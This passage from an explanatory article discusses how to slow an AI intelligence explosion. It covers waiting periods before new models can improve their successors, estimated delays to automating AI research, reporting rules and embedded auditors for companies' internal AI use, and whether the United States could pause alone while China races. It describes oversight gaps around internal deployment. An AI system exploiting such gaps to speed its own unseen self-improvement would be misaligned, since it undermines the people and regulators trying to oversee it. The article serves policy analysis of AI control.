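The two assessments are compatible, because six weeks can be a large part of one company's lead without making much difference to AI progress as a whole. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the run can start in January with better methods than it would have had in November. A reader of the announcement pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which, unlike the delay, could slow its research.

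Lengthening every round of self-improvement would slow it more effectively. Amodei proposes a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, in which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are median estimates and are very uncertain. The group assumed that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland considers generous.

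Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day wait as an experiment. If it kept the wait in place throughout the takeoff, the estimated delays would be about two weeks and four weeks.

In these estimates, full automation is delayed by roughly one waiting period. The later milestone is delayed about twice as long, presumably because more rounds of improvement happen before it. The longer wait would seriously hinder a FOOM that takes a week, since a new model could not work on its successor for at least two months. It would add a few months to an explosion that takes a year or two.

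### Who would notice

Companies use their new models internally before releasing them, so AI research could become highly automated without anyone outside knowing. Chan and colleagues examined reporting rules, including laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They found that the rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies have to measure. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but these are incomplete and hard to compare.

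Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving, and any incidents involving internal systems. They also suggest placing independent auditors inside some companies, much as American nuclear regulators and bank supervisors already do. Amodei supports this and says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

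Occasional inspections would be too slow during an intelligence explosion. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying acceleration. If progress were ten times as fast, a company would make more than two years' worth of today's progress in that time. Chan and colleagues therefore argue that governments should prepare their responses in advance and activate them when the evidence arrives.

Amodei thinks governments should be able to block a company's internal training runs and deployments, as well as its public releases, if they pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland agrees, but expects disputes about which risks are unacceptable because the science of measuring them is immature. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse badly designed powers to hold back every company except one it favours.

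### Whether one country could stop

Lifland and Amodei disagree most about how long a slowdown would have to last. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, but that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international agreement, mainly with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want companies to resume development as slowly as they could without losing.

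Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which limits how long the United States could stop by itself without falling behind. A lead of that size might be enough to fix a particular fault or improve security, but not for the slowdown Lifland thinks necessary. If he is right, a fast rise could continue even if every American company noticed it and wanted to stop.
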